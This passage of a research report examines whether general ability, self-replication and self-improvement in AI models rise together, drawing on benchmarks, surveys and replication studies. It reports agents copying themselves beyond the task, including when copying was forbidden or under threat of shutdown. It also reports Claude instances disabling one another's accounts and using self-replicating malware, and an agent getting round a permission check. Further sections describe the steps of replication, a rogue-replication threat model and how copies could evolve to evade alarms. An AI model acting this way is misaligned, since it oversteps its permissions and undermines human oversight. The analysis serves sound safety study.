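Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. That stage can add a lot of capability. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

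Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of capability show no sudden change to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output, such as longer reasoning. For now, it is safer to treat the loss record as evidence that pretraining has sped up at one company than as a measure of how fast AI is improving itself.

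### Benchmarks, time horizons, surveys and trials

A more direct test is whether AI can do the work of an AI researcher. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster or predicting the best settings for a large training run from small ones. With two hours for each task, the best AI agents of the time found easy gains quickly and scored four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

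Tests of this kind are now largely too easy for newer models. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so they can show that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much. These tests also leave out much of a researcher's job, because someone has already chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer.

#### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person nearly five hours. It does not mean that the model can work for that long, or that it takes that long.

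Time horizons once doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, which is more than a tenfold increase each year. The tasks are mostly in software, and the horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for work that nobody checks. Longer horizons also don't translate directly into faster research. If a person needs three hours to check the model's solution to a five-hour task, the model can save at most two hours.

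#### Asking the staff

In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. Over the same period, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at twice their previous rate. Both figures can be right, because even if AI cuts the time needed to set up an experiment from a week to an afternoon, the experiment may still have to wait for processors and may still find nothing.

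METR (2026) tried to address this in a survey of 349 technical workers by asking about speed and value separately. For example, an engineer might use AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of a day. The gain in speed is huge, but the gain in value is small if the chart was never worth a day's work.

Average speed-ups can also mislead. *wunan's Shortform* cites Anthropic figures in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 times but a mean of over 3, because a minority gave very large estimates.

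METR sharply criticized how Anthropic used such evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the framing was poor, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before then. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests.

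In a July note, METR (2026) reports that four of 18 Anthropic respondents to a later survey thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding. The small sample makes this estimate imprecise. If those 18 were a random sample of a large staff, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

#### Trials and lines of code

A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions. In 2025, METR published one in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools because the trial tested those of early 2025. The more lasting lesson is that people can misjudge how AI affects their speed.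 Trials are also becoming harder to run because they need people who are willing to work without AI.

Companies can count output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR's Kwa (2026) acknowledges that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but argues that under standard economic assumptions, researchers became more than twice as productive. For example, suppose research output is proportional to the square root of code multiplied by everything else. Eight times as much code with no change in the rest would give √8, or about 2.8, times as much output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Kwa's argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, but language models can produce a lot of code that a person would have written in fewer lines or not at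 all.

### Do these results count as recursive?

Gong and colleagues describe self-improvement along three dimensions: how long the changes last, how much of the system they can alter, and how much of the cycle the system completes without outside help. One can increase without the others. Self-modifying agents complete most of the cycle alone, but they can usually alter only their scaffolding or the weights of a fairly small model. A laboratory can alter everything, including the training method and the tests, but needs people to complete the cycle. Gong and colleagues also observe that many current systems keep what they learn without changing the procedures that produce their updates, which alone would rule out recursive self-improvement.

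Hyperagents and SEAL go further than that, since both got better at part of the process of improving themselves. But they did so for a limited number of rounds, inside a framework that people built, and neither result shows that each new gain takes fewer resources than the last.

Sunehag's test is harder to apply to laboratories. Anthropic's models clearly help produce their successors, but it is unclear whether each gain takes less work than the last. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the compute still grew, and so presumably did the amount Anthropic spent on running AI assistants. The estimates of algorithmic progress would help show whether each gain now takes less work, but Anthropic redacted them.

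The rate of improvement also may not keep rising after it has doubled. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the old rate for three more years, they will make as much progress as six years at the old rate would have brought. If the rate instead doubles every year, to 4, 8 and then 16 times the old rate, they will make 28 years' worth. One year of data is consistent with either path. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

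Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the question into three conditions: better AI must provide more research labour, more labour must produce more research even when computing power is limited, and more research must produce better AI. He considers the evidence for the first much stronger than he had thought. The second has held so far, since research sped up about twofold without a shortage of computing power for experiments, but he thinks one could still appear later. He therefore takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

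No published result yet establishes that self-improvement reliably accelerates, either in a single agent or in a laboratory. A laboratory could test this more directly by applying the comparison that Liu and colleagues favour to last year's best model and this year's, with each working without human help. Research-engineering benchmarks already do this on a small scale, with tasks that last hours. A test of recursion would also have to let the models choose the research questions, and run long enough for them to produce a better model rather than just a faster program.

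## Do these abilities rise together in current models?

Most tests of self-replication and self-improvement measure one ability at a time. Researchers have often checked whether the same models do well at exams, puzzles and programming, but they have compared self-replication with other abilities in detail only once, and have hardly compared skill at AI research at all.

### How a general factor comes out of test scores

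In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain it. To estimate this factor, researchers often put all the tests on a common scale, calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, and then find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. This sum is called the first principal component.

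If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the component's share of the total variation is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*.

Five unrelated tests give 20%, which is one test's worth. Correlations of 0.5 give 60%, and correlations of 0.9 give 92%.

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If a replication test had a loading of 0.8, the factor would account for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in its scores, and luck and skills specific to replication would account for the other 36%. If a test of AI research had a loading of 0.7 and shared only the factor with the replication test, the two tests would correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A higher correlation would suggest that they also share another skill, such as working at a command line.

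A high loading doesn't show that a single capacity produces the scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical regularity from the theory that one capacity causes it. Tests can also correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small skills, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916.

### What the factor studies have found

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors underlying benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor across 591 models. They called it "achievement" rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. Ruan and colleagues (2024) condensed benchmark scores into several components, which they used to predict models'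 performance on other tasks.

*ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since a set that omits some kinds of ability can't reveal factors for them. More recent studies mostly find one large factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one, though it didn't fully explain the correlations between similar tests, such as two that both contain mathematics. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one, as did Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied set of tests.

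| Study | Sample | Share of variation due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

In humans the figure is typically 40% to 60%. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a narrow set of tests gives a larger first factor. Krakauer's five tests are all text-based and cover knowledge, mathematics, science or programming, while Epoch AI's include video and computer use.

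Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as models specialise, but he has far too few recent models to support this. The factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024. It explained 64% among four models released since September 2024, but random scores for so few models often produce a first component nearly as large. After removing the general factor, he found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he reads as trade-offs that the factor had masked. But removing the common component from five tests with equal loadings forces the remainders to sum to zero, so their correlations average about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

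Epoch AI found a smaller, only borderline significant second component. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents, for instance in a simulated company, but weaker at video and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. Self-replication requires a model to work as an agent, so a replication test might well load on this component as well as on the general one, but none of these studies reports a loading for such a test.

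Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. However, self-replication would arrive with general ability in a deep world, whether or not anyone wanted it, while in a contingent world developers would have to train for it or for something close to it, such as server administration, which many do train for.

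### Replication and general scores

Pan and colleagues compared the replication success of the 32 models they tested with scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark that covers coding, data analysis, mathematics, language, instruction following and reasoning. Success had a correlation of 0.694 with the LiveBench average, 0.709 with the language score and 0.695 with the coding score. Every model that replicated had an average above 39.

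A correlation of 0.694 means that the general score accounts for about half of the variation in success (0.694² = 0.48). With 32 models, the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.84, though this is approximate because 21 of the models never succeeded. The differences between 0.694, 0.695 and 0.709 are therefore too small to show whether language, coding or overall ability matters most.

The paper is also inconsistent in several places. Its results section lists language and coding as the skills most closely correlated with replication, but its introduction lists reasoning, language and instruction following. It reports 11 successful systems in one place and nine in another. It gives Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B a success rate of 70%, but later describes Qwen2.5-72B as the most successful model. Some of these passages may come from an earlier draft.

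Larger models tended to do better, but size alone is a poor predictor of success. Qwen2.5-32B matched the success rate of the 123-billion-parameter Mistral model with about a quarter of the parameters. The most quoted result is that success rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, but the results section lists a 30% success rate for Qwen2.5-14B. The 10% may belong to Phi-4, the only other model of about that size, in which case two models of about the same size differed threefold.

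The threshold of 39 is consistent with a single scale of ability, on which replication needs more than easier tasks do. A weak model that replicated reliably would have been evidence against this idea, and Pan and colleagues found none. But the threshold is specific to their task, in which the agent had a password and start-up scripts. A harder task would presumably have a higher threshold.

Weak models also faced tighter limits on time and on how much text they could handle at once, so some of their failures may not have come from low general ability. The smaller models had a third as much time as the larger ones, mainly because larger models' files take longer to copy. The text limits ranged from about 4,000 tokens to a million. When the record of a trial grew too long, the scaffolding dropped the oldest part, so a model with a limit of 4,000 tokens could lose track of steps it had already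 taken.

Even a correlation like this seems to be missing for AI research. RE-Bench and similar tests have covered only a few models at a time, and no published study seems to score one large set of models on both research and replication. The nearest substitutes are two of Epoch AI's benchmarks, WeirdML and GSO-Bench. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, and in GSO-Bench they make software run faster. Their weights in the general component are 0.26 and 0.22, compared with 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science. Research-like programming therefore appears to rise with other abilities, but both tasks have clear scores and don't test whether a model can choose what to study.

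### When a smaller model replicates more often

In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in 33% of runs, while the older and larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 19%. Each model had fewer than 50 runs, so the gap could be due to chance and doesn't clearly show that replication ability can improve without an increase in model size.

Model size is also ambiguous here, because Qwen3.5-122B uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. The model with fewer parameters therefore does more calculation per token. The two models also ran on different hardware and in different scaffolding. The step-by-step counts from Air and colleagues show where the gap arose.

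| Step | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gained full control of the target | 30 of 47 | 28 of 48 |
| Then launched a second agent to do the copying | 15 of 30 | 27 of 28 |
| Then produced a working copy | 9 of 15 | 16 of 27 |

The models were about equally good at breaking in, and once the second agent was running, each succeeded about 60% of the time. Nearly all of the difference came from the handover between the two agents, which was needed only because the researchers split the job to keep each agent's record short. Scaffolding may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, because Qwen3.6-35B used the same software as Qwen3.6-27B but launched the second agent in only 10 of 25 cases.

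#### Does newer training explain it?

Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B make a better comparison because they have the same number of parameters and ran on the same type of hardware in the same scaffolding. Alibaba Cloud gives their benchmark scores.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 86.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 40.5 | 51.5 |
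| SkillsBench (agent tasks) | 4.4 | 28.7 |
| Tool Decathlon (using many tools) | 28.7 | 26.9 |
| Full control of the target | 9 of 25 runs | 25 of 31 runs |
| Working copy of itself | 0 of 25 runs | 4 of 31 runs |

Knowledge hardly changed, while command-line work and hacking improved a great deal. The rise in full control, from 36% to 81%, is much too large to be chance, but the rise in working copies, from none to four, could be. Newer training therefore probably explains the improvement in hacking and may explain the improvement in replication. Pan and colleagues saw something similar in Meta's models, where Llama 3.3 completed 32% more of the steps towards replication than a Llama 3.1 model of the same size released less than five months earlier.

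The two Qwen models weren't exactly equal in general ability. The newer one also scored higher on programming puzzles (80.4 against 74.6). Both scored 85 on a knowledge test, but scores that high leave limited room to show improvement.

Agent skill and knowledge can also move in opposite directions. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports that this model scores 59.3 at command-line work, against 52.5 for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The larger model leads by 70.4 to 66.0 on SuperGPQA, a broad test of specialist knowledge, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6-27B*. A single scale of ability can't explain both results. If replication depends mainly on agent skill, scores on knowledge tests could be a poor guide to whether a model can replicate itself.

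### Why the correlation does not settle the matter

Suppose researchers tested many models and found these correlations, which are invented:

- replication and general score: 0.65;
- replication and coding: 0.70;
- general score and coding: 0.90.

The first correlation makes general ability look important. But models with high general scores are nearly always good at coding too, so the useful comparison is between models that code equally well. A partial correlation estimates this by removing from both replication and general score whatever coding predicts:

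(0.65 − 0.70 × 0.90) ÷ √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.90²)) = 0.02 ÷ 0.311 = 0.06.

In this invented case, among models that code equally well, a higher general score would be almost no help in predicting replication. With the general score held fixed, replication and coding still have a correlation of about 0.35. Coding seems to matter and general ability doesn't, although both initially looked strongly correlated with replication.

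Small errors change the result a lot. If the first correlation were 0.70 instead of 0.65, the result would be 0.22 instead of 0.06, and a sample of 32 models leaves an uncertainty much larger than 0.05 in that correlation. The two scores in Pan and colleagues' data also overlap, because coding is one of the six parts of the LiveBench average.

A near-zero partial correlation between general ability and replication, with coding held fixed, also has two possible explanations. Coding practice may make models better at replication, while general ability merely tends to accompany coding practice. Or general ability may make models better at coding, which in turn makes them better at replication. The partial correlation would be near zero in either case, even though general ability is the ultimate cause in the second.

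### Confounders and how to separate them

Unrelated abilities can look related across models because newer models do better on almost everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, nearly as high as the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category, but it warns that wide ranges of release dates and computing power inflate such figures. When Krakauer removed the steady rise in scores over time, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date accounts for part of the factor but not most of it.

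Model size may account for more. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor on one large leaderboard appeared to be a proxy for model size, and that it disappeared in a statistical model that treated size separately. Size could also explain the results in Pan and colleagues' sample, where the largest model had more than 70 times as many parameters as the smallest. Release date matters little in that sample, because nearly all of the models came out within about eight months. Date is harder to rule out in the Palisade comparisons, because the Claude and GPT models that replicated most often were also the newest.

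If general scores and replication rise together, general scores can serve as a warning sign for replication, whatever the reason for the correlation. The correlation alone doesn't show that general ability brings replication with it, because model size could raise both separately or could be the means by which developers raise general ability.

Unequal preparation can also hide a real connection between abilities, because two equally able models will score differently if only one has been trained on that type of task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gave every model the same preparation for a task before comparing them, and the models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks then agreed much more closely. Unequal preparation had made the abilities look more separate than they were, and the same could be true of the Qwen models.

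An experiment could apply this idea to replication. Researchers would take four versions of one model, saved at different stages of pretraining so that they differ in general ability but not in size. They would make two copies of each version and give one copy from each pair the same practice at ordinary server work. They would then run all eight copies in two kinds of scaffolding, with equal time and equal limits on text. With 100 trials of each of the 16 combinations, a success rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

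If practice let the least able version replicate as well as the most able, replication would depend mainly on agent training. If the more able versions stayed well ahead after equal practice, general ability would matter apart from that training. If the versions' ranking changed with the scaffolding, some existing comparisons between models may reflect differences in scaffolding more than differences between the models. Testing the same 16 combinations on AI research tasks would also show whether replication and research skill are more closely related than general ability alone predicts.

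## Would an AI that had one of these abilities gain the others?

Whether an AI with one of these abilities would gain another depends on what it can do, what it has access to and what it tends to do. Correlations between the abilities can't settle this, and each link from one ability to another needs its own argument.

### From general intelligence to the rest

At a high enough level, general intelligence includes the skills needed for self-replication and self-improvement almost by definition. Setting up a server and designing an experiment on a neural network are both cognitive tasks, so a system that outperformed experts at nearly every cognitive task could do both, given its own weights, a second computer and enough processors. This doesn't follow for a system at the level of the median human, where Genewein and colleagues put AGI, because the median human can do neither.

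The better-known argument is about motives. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) retells it, they would also try to become more efficient, and nobody would have to program any of this in. Suppose an agent's only goal is to translate as many old letters as possible. It can't translate any once it is switched off, and it can translate more with extra processors or a better method. It therefore has a reason to stay on, acquire processors and improve itself.

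Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list of intermediate goals as self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

Self-improvement is on that list, but self-replication isn't. The argument covers self-replication only as a means to the agent's goal, since a second copy can also work towards that goal and can continue if the first is shut down. The argument also implies that an agent has a reason to avoid redesigning itself, because a redesigned version might have different goals, while an exact copy would have the same ones. It therefore supports copying more strongly than self-improvement for an agent that can't check what its successor will want.

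#### From having a reason to acting on it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates: that things like resources would help with many goals, and that intelligent agents will actually pursue them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, an AI might see that a copy of itself would be useful and not make one, because it also cares about staying within its permissions.

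In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that, for most goals, an agent does better by avoiding shutdown. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or go through a door that leads to any of three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, there is only a one in four chance that it will prefer to shut down.

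Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose that, instead of shutting down, the agent can enter a "Dreamland" of nine harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which it can never return. By the same reasoning, it will now choose Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. Either adding such states is an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Moreover, an agent acts on the goals it has, and training doesn't pick those at random.

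Other philosophers have reached mixed conclusions about the thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to study an agent with randomly chosen desires, and concluded that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to promote its own survival or enhancement. Critics reply that the models leave out the actions the thesis is about, those that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little unless we know the agent's goals. *The Veto Variable* defends a version of the argument but concedes that it yields "an incentive, not a prediction".

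### Do agents copy themselves unasked?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* with agents running as services on a cluster, a group of computers where one command can start more instances of a service. The researchers never instructed the agents to copy themselves, but copying was the obvious solution to the problems the agents faced.

In one scenario, the agent had to keep its workload at a healthy level. Its response time then tripled, which it could fix by running three instances instead of one. In the other, it had to keep its service available while an automated process shut instances down. The process would also remove any instances added in the same place, so the agent had to set up a separate deployment.

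The researchers counted a trial as "overuse" if the agent made more copies than the task needed. They then calculated a risk score for each model:

risk = replication rate × (0.5 × overuse rate + 0.5 × severity).

Severity is the total number of copies over ten trials, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Under heavy load, o4-mini replicated in 90% of trials and overused in 60%, and its 32 copies gave it a severity of about 1. Its risk score was therefore 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4 replicated every time but never overused, and scored 0.05. Severity rises very steeply in this scenario, from about 0.1 at 20 copies to about 1 at 27, and is still about 1 at 66.

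The paper's main finding is that over half of 21 models showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication" under pressure. The 21 entries cover only 18 models, because three appear twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Under heavy load, 14 entries overused at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. Under threat of termination, 11 overused at least once and only eight did so in at least half.

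| Model | Overuse under heavy load | Overuse under threat of termination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Across the 21 entries, the average rate of overuse was 34% under load and 32% under threat, although the two scenarios counted overuse somewhat differently. Some models overused much more often under threat, and others much less often. If all these models had a drive to survive, the threat should have made overuse more common.

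Much of the overuse under load may come from adding instances too soon. After Qwen3-8B started a second instance, its readings were still bad. With reasoning turned on, its reasoning included the possibility that the readings might be out of date, and it checked whether the new instance was running. Without reasoning, it was more likely to add several instances at once. Turning reasoning on reduced overuse from 70% of trials to 50%.

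In the threat scenario, the agent had instructions to keep its service running, and the researchers defined success as setting up a separate deployment. The results therefore can't show whether the agent was trying to survive or doing its job too thoroughly.

In a variation on the load scenario, Zhang and colleagues forbade agents to use the cluster's resources, then also warned them that they would be shut down if they failed. The ban cut o4-mini's replication rate from 90% to 20%, and the added threat raised it to 30%. That rise was one extra trial out of ten, and overuse rose from none to two trials, but the researchers see a worrying tendency to ignore limits when survival is at stake. Their figures show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating under the ban, while Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in all ten trials, though never more than the task required. Their text, however, says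 that the Claude models stopped.

The study is better evidence of what agents tend to do than of what they can do, because starting another instance took only a standard command. For closed models such as Claude, the copies contained only the agent program and still relied on the developer's servers.

A later Anthropic experiment comes closer to what Omohundro described. According to SecurityWeek, three instances of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a shared program in a different language, and at first they had no information about one another. Within four hours, they had concluded that the others were deliberately blocking them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts to kill rival processes and used self-replicating malware. They fought one another to finish the task, which is the kind of behaviour the instrumental argument predicts, but the model did not copy itself.

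### From replication to improvement

Kinniment and colleagues warned that copies of an AI could use their resources to make more copies, fine-tune themselves, write better scaffolding and possibly train more advanced successors. More copies provide more research labour, as in the growth model Ord describes. But copies also use computing power that research needs for experiments.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 processors. Each copy of its AI researcher uses one processor and can plan and analyse one experiment a day. Each experiment uses ten processors for a day.

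| Copies | Processors left | Experiments the processors allow | Experiments completed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 95 | 50 |
| 90 | 910 | 91 | 90 |
| 200 | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Each new copy adds an experiment until there are about 90 copies. Any copy beyond that has nothing useful to do and takes a processor away from the experiments, so 500 copies achieve no more than 50.

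This is too pessimistic if extra copies can make the experiments better. Suppose that doubling the number of copies makes each experiment 20% more valuable, because the copies discuss it more carefully first. Going from 90 copies to 180 would reduce the number of experiments from 90 to 82 but raise their total value from 90 to about 98 (82 × 1.2). Another doubling would lower the total value to about 92. Copies of the same model may also contribute less than the same number of different researchers, because they are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes.

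A real laboratory's computing power also grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold each year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down). With ten times as many processors, the laboratory in the example could use about 900 copies productively. But here the research speeds up because the laboratory buys processors and improves algorithms. The AI's ability to copy itself adds little, because the staff could start the copies just as easily.

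Copies that spread to other people's devices differ because each one adds computing power, but the devices are slow and scattered. On the television boxes that Zhou and Freeman tested, a copy would issue a command about every 43 minutes. If 133,000 copies ran on two million hijacked boxes, together they would issue about 4.5 million commands a day, but a task that needed 1,000 commands in sequence would still take a month.

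Such a network could try thousands of installation scripts at once and share the best ones. It would struggle to train a larger model, because the processors in a training run normally have to exchange a lot of data and household connections are slow. Scattered copies could therefore probably improve their notes and scaffolding, but to improve the model itself they would probably need to get into a data centre or rent one.

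### From replication to adaptation

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would act on AI systems and favour selfish ones. Selection requires that systems differ, that their successors inherit the differences, and that some differences lead to more successors. Hendrycks thought competition between companies would meet these conditions, because companies would keep and copy whichever systems brought them the most influence or profit.

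*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies similar reasoning to self-replicating AI systems. Copies that are better at avoiding detection, making money or resisting interference should replace the rest. Exact copies of the weights can't evolve in this way, but the notes and scaffolding that copies carry can vary.

Suppose 99 of every 100 copies of an AI worm each leave an average of 1.1 working copies per round. The other copy has a note that helps it avoid a common alarm, and it leaves an average of 1.5. If its offspring inherit the note, the ratio of copies with the note to copies without it grows by a factor of about 1.36 (1.5 ÷ 1.1) each round, and copies with the note are the majority after 15 rounds. If the offspring inherit only the weights, the note is lost when somebody shuts down the copy that has it.

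The population in this example adapts even if no single copy learns anything, much as bacteria become resistant to a drug without any bacterium learning to resist it. Replication can therefore make a population adaptive without making the individual system adaptive. If copies can also write useful notes themselves, the population doesn't have to wait for helpful changes to arise by chance.

Selection doesn't require self-replication either. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check and saves the trick as a reusable skill. Because the trick earns high scores, the agent keeps using it, and a model trained on the agent's work may learn it too. The developer's scoring selects for the trick, so adding a security check to the scoring would stop it from spreading.

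The main weakness in Hendrycks's argument as it applies to commercial AI is that developers can choose which traits to keep, as dog breeders do, although competition may push them to choose badly. Nobody would choose the traits of copies that had escaped human control. Even then, selection would favour whatever traits produced the most copies, and these need not include general intelligence. When Hintze selected small models only for copying themselves efficiently, they lost a component that more capable models need.

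### From improvement to generality

A system that gets better at AI research might become more general in two ways. Its new skill might carry over to other fields, or it might use that skill to build a more general successor.

The evidence that skills carry over from one area to another is mixed. Changes that Hyperagents made to its own improvement procedure helped in several domains. But Qwen3.6-35B was much better than its predecessor at command-line work and no better on a broad test of knowledge. Kelly and colleagues tested models on questions chosen because people find them easy, and the models were nearly perfect at mathematics but made most of their mistakes on pictures. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that a better chatbot at Anthropic led to better coding agents, which led to better autonomous agents. Skills may have carried over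 there, but Anthropic was also working on all three.

An AI could build a general successor even if its own skill at AI research didn't carry over to other fields. None of the people who programmed Deep Blue could have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, and an AI system that knew nothing about law could in principle train one that did. AI research is unusual because skill in this one narrow field can produce ability in all the others.

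The difficulty is checking the results. A system can test whether its successor writes faster programs by running them, but to test whether the successor gives good legal advice, it needs expert judgements, records of past cases, or some legal knowledge of its own. Without these, it will tend to improve what it can measure, and its successors may become far better at programming and mathematics while improving little elsewhere. People can supply the missing judgements, but then the narrow system hasn't produced a general one by itself.

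### Rogue replication as a chain of conditions

In 2024, METR named a threat model that combines several of these links "rogue replication". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as an agent, or a small group of agents, that can copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown. The result is a population of agents that sustains itself and keeps running without authorisation after its original task is over.

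| Condition | Does it need general ability? |
|---|---|
| The agent has access to a copy of its weights | No, if the weights are public or someone else has stolen them; probably a good deal, if the agent has to steal them from a well-defended developer |
| It starts to spread | No, if a person releases it; otherwise this depends on what it tends to do |
| It gets computers | Little for badly protected devices, more for well-defended ones |
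| It installs working copies | Some; a model with 27 billion parameters can do it in easy tests |
| It keeps finding new computers or earns enough to rent them | Little while easy targets last, probably much more after that |
| It survives attempts to shut it down | Little if nobody tries hard; probably a great deal against determined defenders |

People can meet the first two conditions for the agent, so a criminal with a downloadable model could start the process. Air and colleagues point out that a leading model acting alone would first have to copy out or recreate its weights. They also report that leading agents have tried to copy themselves out in controlled evaluations. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) writes that AI agents have already broken out of their containment and into other systems, but that full escape is still hypothetical.

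General ability probably matters most for the last two conditions, which have to hold for months or years. A copy on a rented processor would have to keep earning its rent, and find new sources of income when banks or customers discovered what it was. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take people weeks, and notes that GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. If this time horizon has since doubled every three and a half to four months, it would pass a 40-hour working week around the end of 2026. That comparison is rough, because the tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly in software and don't involve an opponent.

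A specialised AI might be able to keep spreading without general intelligence. Biological viruses persist although they can do almost nothing except infect and reproduce, and an AI worm that was good only at breaking in, copying itself and hiding could do a lot of damage. But viruses persist partly because their hosts can't quickly redesign themselves, whereas people defending computers can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines. A specialised worm would last only while new flaws it could exploit kept appearing, or while enough owners failed to install the repairs.

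## Do safety policies treat the three as separate dangers?

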